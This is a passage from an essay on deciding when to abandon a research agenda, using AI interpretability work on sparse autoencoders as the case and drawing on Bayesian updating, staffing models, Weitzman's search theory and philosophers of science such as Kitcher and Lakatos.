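Sam Marks's objection to DeepMind's probing test fits the second row, where a good method has a low pass rate, because he thought a sparse probe might well lose even with a perfect SAE. Neel Nanda replied that a useful SAE should help with tasks people care about, which supports the higher pass rate in the first row. So the two can agree on every experimental result and still end up at 4% and 21%.

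The third row is about how independent the tests are. Most of the failed tests used the same family of SAEs, so one badly trained family could explain them all. A fifth failure with the same SAEs would leave the 12% roughly unchanged, because it would mostly add to the suspicion of a shared flaw. A failure with unrelated SAEs would lower it to about 7%. Repeating the main probing tests on Llama, with another group's SAEs, was therefore more informative than several further tests on Gemma would have been.

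In this example, the starting probability matters less than whether someone trusts the tasks. Someone who began at 60% instead of 30% would be at about 12.5% after four fair and independent failures. That is closer to the 4% reached from 30% than the estimate of the person who distrusts the tasks is.

A success on a fair task multiplies the odds by five (0.5/0.1), which cancels nearly three failures and raises the 4% back to 17%. If the task is so easy that a mediocre method would succeed 40% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the 4% becomes 5%. Whether the SAEs' success at suppressing regular expressions should have changed anyone's mind depends on which kind of task it was. Smith and colleagues thought it was niche and easy, which corresponds to the 5% estimate.

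A weak baseline has a similar effect. Suppose a transformative method beats it 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%. A success then multiplies the odds that the method is transformative by only 1.5, but a failure divides them by four. Beating a weak baseline is therefore little reason to stay, but losing to one is stronger evidence against the method than losing to a strong baseline.

The danger is that people choose these numbers after seeing the results. A supporter who expected a 50% pass rate before the test can decide after a failure that 20% was more realistic, and keep most of their confidence. A critic can similarly decide after a success that the test was easy. Either adjustment can be honest, since people can learn from a failed test that it was a bad test. But the adjustment is much more credible if somebody suggested it before the test.

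### From a probability to a number of people

A fall in probability doesn't by itself tell a team how many people to move. That also depends on how quickly extra people stop being useful. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that going from one person to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. If an agenda has probability p of working and value v if it does, n people on it are worth p v ln n. With N people to divide between two agendas, a manager wants to maximise

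$$p_1v_1\ln n+p_2v_2\ln(N-n)$$

The best split is the one at which moving one more person either way gains nothing, so that p₁v₁/n equals p₂v₂/(N − n). This gives

$$\frac{n}{N}=\frac{p_1v_1}{p_1v_1+p_2v_2}$$

A field should therefore divide its people among agendas in proportion to each agenda's probability of working times its value. With 20 people and two equally valuable agendas that each have a 30% chance of working, the best split is 10–10. If one agenda's chance falls to 10%, its share becomes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or a quarter, and the best split is 5–15.

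Moving all 20 people to the stronger agenda would be a premature exit, because the first person on the weaker agenda adds far more than the twentieth on the stronger one. With one person on the weaker agenda and 19 on the stronger, the marginal returns are 0.1/1 and 0.3/19, so the return on the weaker agenda is more than six times as large. Under the same formula, the dispute over task choice becomes a dispute over how many people to assign to each agenda. At 4%, the weaker agenda should get about two of the 20 people, and at 21% it should get about eight.

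The logarithm has a built-in bias against leaving completely, though, because ln n falls without limit as n approaches zero. A different curve can give a different answer. The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used one in which n people on a method have a chance p(1 − e^(−kn)) of solving a problem. Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. If only one of two methods can work, the best number to put on the better one is

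$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

or all N of them if the formula gives more than N. The table applies this to 20 people and methods with chances of 30% and 10%.

| k (illustrative) | Share of a method's potential that ten people reach | Best split, better method first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 20–0 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 15–5 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 12–8 |

So the 5–15 result isn't general. When methods need a lot of people, most people should work on the better one, but when a few people can do most of what is possible with a method, the split should be nearly even.

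Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little. Suppose a method reaches its full potential only with all 20 people. On his curve, a group of five reaches about 16% of that potential, and dividing the workforce is a mistake.

Both situations occur within SAE research. Training SAEs across a whole modern model takes a large team and a lot of computing power, so a small effort would achieve little. One person with a modest budget can work with SAEs that have already been trained. A team could reasonably stop such training entirely while continuing some work with existing SAEs, which is roughly what DeepMind's team said it would do.

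These splits cover everyone working on the problem, across all teams. Suppose one team has 8 of the 20 people, with 4 on each agenda, and the other teams together have 6 on each. If the first team moves everyone off the weaker agenda, the overall split becomes 6–14, close to the best split of 5–15. A team can therefore be right to leave an agenda completely even when the field as a whole should only reduce its work on it. But if every team makes the same calculation without considering the others, the split becomes 0–20, with nobody left on the weaker agenda.

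### The value of waiting

A team can also stay a little longer to find out more. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves better choices open later. Suppose a team has five years before its results are needed and an alternative agenda that reliably produces work worth 10 a year. The old agenda has a 20% chance of producing 30 a year and otherwise produces 2, for an average of 7.6. Based on these averages alone, the team should leave, which would produce work worth 50 over the five years.

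But suppose one more year on the old agenda would reveal which kind it is. The team would produce an average of 7.6 that year. For the remaining four years, it would stay if the news was good and otherwise leave, averaging 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 a year. The total is 63.6, so staying for a year is better even though the old agenda looks worse.

The argument fails if the year would teach the team nothing. A team that can explain away every failure gets no option value from staying, because no result would make it leave. The argument also changes if another group spends the year on the old agenda and publishes what it finds. The team can then leave at once, produce 10, and still choose correctly afterwards, for a total of 66. That is better than staying if the team would lose less than 12, or a little over a year of normal output, by coming back. If nobody stays on the old agenda, the total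 from leaving drops back to 50.

A team that stays on an agenda too long keeps getting disappointing results, which eventually give it good reason to leave. If it leaves too early, it produces no more results on that agenda, so its estimate of the agenda's value won't change unless someone else continues the work. Leaving is therefore much safer when others stay and their tools and results are public.

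In the earlier example, researchers who left after four failures would abandon one in 16 transformative agendas if the tasks were fair and the failures independent, and 41% if the tasks suited the method badly. An abandoned agenda produces no further results whether or not leaving was a mistake, so the lack of later results is not evidence that leaving was right.

### Which agenda to try first

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order in which to investigate several uncertain options. In his example, a company that wants a cheaper way to make something can develop either or both of two technologies, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing.

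The company should develop omega first, even though alpha looks better on almost every measure. Leaving aside development time and interest, which Weitzman included, alpha is worth 62.5 on its own and omega 28. If the company starts with alpha, it will want to try omega afterwards whatever alpha saves, because a saving of 240 would be so much larger than either of alpha's possible results. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work since Weitzman, explains the order the same way. If the company starts with omega, there is a 20% chance that omega succeeds and the company never has to pay for alpha. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average and starting with alpha 75, and the difference comes from the 20% chance of saving the 15 that alpha costs. With time and interest included, the figures are 56.3 and 55.9.

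Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price z. This is the size of a guaranteed reward that would make a person indifferent between taking it and paying to investigate the option as well. For an option that costs c and pays R with probability p, and otherwise nothing,

$$z=R-\frac{c}{p}$$

For omega, z is 240 − 20/0.2 = 140. For alpha, the version of the formula for two positive rewards gives a z of 70. The best policy is to investigate the remaining option with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best reward found so far exceeds every remaining reservation price.

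The reservation price doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so the rule favours trying long shots early. This supports the SAE investment of 2023 and 2024 to some extent. An agenda with a modest chance of making whole models interpretable was worth trying before the safer options, even if it was likely to fail.

Under this rule, bad news can also reverse the order in which agendas should be tried. Suppose an agenda would be worth 100 if it succeeded and the next serious attempt costs 6. At a 30% chance of success, its reservation price is 80. At 10% it is 40, so an alternative with a price of 60 should come first. At 4% it is −50, so the attempt isn't worth making even with no alternative. Money already spent doesn't appear in the formula, but the tools it paid for can lower the cost of later attempts. If they cut the cost of the next attempt from 6 to 2, the reservation price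 at 10% returns to 80. Gemma Scope is a reason to keep trying SAEs on new problems because it lowers the cost of doing so, not because it was expensive.

Weitzman acknowledged how much his proof depends on assuming that a searcher can't abandon a project halfway, work on two at once, or learn about one option from another. DeepMind's team did all of these. For example, its disappointment with SAEs also made it pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, which are close relatives. Weitzman thought that, other things being equal, a searcher should try an option earlier if it reveals something about others, but he knew of no simple rule for this. Adam later showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (1999) that reservation prices still give the best policy for a large class of searchers who learn as they go.

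A more important assumption for safety work is that Weitzman's searcher collects nothing until the search is over and then uses only the best option. A company already deploying models needs some protection in the meantime and can use several methods together. Weitzman noted that it could then be best to start with a cheap, low-risk project that brings modest benefits while the search continues. Linear probes for monitoring are a good example, and they would have been worth building early whether or not SAEs succeeded.

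### Why a field should not move all at once

Kitcher asks how a scientific community should divide its work when everybody agrees which idea is better. He imagines that the evidence in 1787 slightly favoured the phlogiston theory of burning until an experiment by Lavoisier tipped it 51% to 49% against the theory. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all abandon phlogiston at once. Each chemist's choice would be sensible, but someone assigning chemists to theories in order to find the truth would never put them all on the same one.

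A natural reply is that scientists can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher accepts this, but points out that working on an idea one thinks is probably false makes sense only as part of a group effort in which others are following the better idea. A researcher who thinks SAEs probably won't transform interpretability can therefore have good reasons to work on them, but the reasons depend on how many others are doing so.

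Kitcher's example of a useful minority is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no available force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks this benefited geology, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.

Selfish motives can also keep a useful minority on a less promising method. Suppose 20 chemists are trying to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 30% chance of working and the other 10%, and k is 1, so a handful of people is enough to give either method close to its full chance. If all of them choose the better method, the chance of success is 30%. If they want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some will prefer the less crowded method. They settle with 15 on the better method and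 5 on the other, and the chance of success is almost 40%. Interpretability researchers who want credit for a discovery have a similar reason to stay with SAEs as others leave.

This can fail when a method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches to it gains nothing and everyone can get stuck on the same method. Kitcher's solution is for laboratory directors to move whole groups at once. But a director can also pull everyone off an agenda at once, and a well-known team that does so may persuade others to follow. DeepMind's announcement was partly meant to persuade the field, which would have been helpful while too many people were working on SAEs and harmful once too few were.

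The model assumes that everyone knows each method's chance of success, which Kitcher calls an idealisation. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised his approach. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, from the University of Pennsylvania, describes an alternative model in which research approaches are points in a landscape that scientists can learn about only by exploring. This model seems closer to SAE research, where Matryoshka SAEs and transcoders are near neighbours of the original method and nobody knew in advance which would do better.

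Researchers who explore a new method and drop it after early failures stop collecting the evidence that could show they were wrong. Suppose a new method succeeds in 60% of projects and the established one in 50%, but nobody knows the new method's success rate. Ten researchers each try the new method once, share their results and drop it if fewer than half succeed. They will drop the better method about 17% of the time. If they instead work in two groups of five that don't share results with each other at first, and each group applies the same rule, both groups will drop it only 10% of the time.

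If the new method really succeeds in only 40% of projects, separation makes it more likely that some researchers will carry on with it. At least one of the two groups does so 53% of the time, compared with 37% for the researchers who share everything. Disagreement in a field should therefore last long enough for researchers to test each option, and then end. Zollman called this "transient diversity" in 2010. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes it as a period in which a community explores rival theories in parallel until it can identify the best one and agree on it, but questions whether diversity determines how efficient the research is.

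Research on stomach ulcers is the usual historical example. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, probably because his stain showed them poorly. Few researchers pursued the bacterial explanation over the next two decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Scholars disagree about how much Palmer's study influenced other researchers, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

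Copying the most successful researchers can also end exploration too early. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members picked at random among the solutions better than their own could outperform groups whose members always picked the best one. This suggests that a researcher who is unhappy with SAEs shouldn't automatically switch to whatever DeepMind's team does next. Any approach doing better than their current one may be a good choice. It is useful for some researchers to stay with SAEs and for those who leave to pursue different approaches.

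### When is an agenda degenerating?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by its own history. A programme has a core of ideas that its members hold on to, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. According to *Lakatos Laudan Feyerabend*, a set of NYU teaching slides, a progressive programme makes new predictions and deals successfully with anomalies, while a degenerating one makes no new predictions and at best keeps up with its problems.

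For SAEs, the core idea is that activations are sums of concept directions that a sparse dictionary can recover. The loss and dictionary size are adjustable. By this standard, the record in March 2025 was mixed. Gated and Matryoshka SAEs fixed known faults, but the prediction that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar data failed. The toxic persona latent discovered in GPT-4o three months later was more like progress.

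In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (eds. Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Lakatos argues that the objective reason to reject a programme is a rival that explains its successes and goes on to predict more. He did not think degeneration alone was enough to justify rejecting a programme, which in practice means deciding "to cease working on it". He also wanted scientists to shelter young programmes from powerful rivals for a while. The theory that heat is the motion of atoms lagged for decades behind theories that ignored atoms, and overtook them only in 1905, when it explained why small particles jiggle in water.

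Lakatos was so patient largely because of the history of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he rejected the simple rule of dropping a theory once an experiment contradicts it, because the rule would make too many past scientists look irrational for persisting.

Applied strictly, Lakatos's standard would have supported only part of DeepMind's move. Linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did, but they couldn't replace SAEs for noticing things like the question marks in DeepMind's data. No rival had taken over both jobs. But Lakatos was asking when scientists may give up on an idea. A safety team has to decide whether the idea is the best use of its next year, so it can leave without having shown that anyone else should.

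Paul Feyerabend, in the same volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, objected that these standards have no practical force without a time limit, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But any limit seems arbitrary. If scientists may wait, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" A supporter of SAEs could use the same argument to justify continuing in 2025, 2027 and 2035.

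The earlier example of waiting gives a partial answer. The team gives up 2.4 (10 minus 7.6) by staying for a year. If the year settles the question, the team gains an average of 4 in each later year. Suppose there is only a 20% chance of settling it, and an inconclusive year leaves everything else unchanged. With five years left, the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 × 4 = 3.2, which is more than the loss, so the team should stay. With four left, the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 × 3 = 2.4, which only equals the loss. With fewer than four left, the team should leave.

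The limit depends on the team's deadline and alternatives, not on a general rule about how science progresses. MIRI reasoned similarly when it left its 2017 research programme because it expected AGI to arrive before the programme succeeded. Feyerabend's objection still applies to a community with no deadline. Two teams with different expectations about AI can reasonably choose different limits for the same agenda.

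### Tests for an exit

These models suggest seven questions to ask about a decision to leave an agenda. People can ask them when making the decision, because none requires knowing how the agenda turned out.

| Test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did someone state beforehand what the method should achieve? | Otherwise people can choose the expected pass rate to fit the result |
| Were the baselines strong? | A win over a weak baseline is poor evidence for staying |
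| Were the failures independent? | Four tests with a shared flaw may count for little more than one |
| Has anyone diagnosed the defect? | A fixable fault and a mistaken aim have opposite implications |
| Is there a better alternative? | A low chance of success can still be the best available |
| Are others continuing? | Without them, nobody will find out if leaving was a mistake |
| Are there written conditions for return? | Without them, a team may ignore good news or never look for it |

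The cause of the failures can matter more than their number. If researchers trace four failures to one fault in the training loss and fix it, the old results are weak evidence about the new version, and the estimate should go most of the way back to 30%. If they trace the failures to a mistaken aim, such as looking for a list of concepts that doesn't exist, even one failure may be enough reason to leave the agenda. The proofs about perceptrons were an excellent diagnosis of networks with a single adjustable layer, but people wrongly applied that diagnosis to networks with more adjustable layers.

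A team can fail some of these tests and still be right to leave. The better its alternative, the less sure it needs to be that its old agenda is hopeless. Larger moves also need stronger evidence. Moving 5 people out of 10 after two related failures is easy to defend, since the change is small and those who remain will produce more evidence. Closing the whole agenda on the same evidence is harder to defend unless other groups are continuing the work.

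Conditions for return are the easiest of the seven to meet. In the updating example, one success on a fair task against a strong baseline raises the chance from 4% to 17%, and a second, independent success raises it to about 51%. A team using those numbers could write down, when it leaves, that it will return after two such successes. It should also name the tasks and baselines that would count, since people who have moved on have an incentive to dismiss a success as niche. Finally, it should set a date for someone to check, because a team that has stopped working on an agenda may also stop reading about it.
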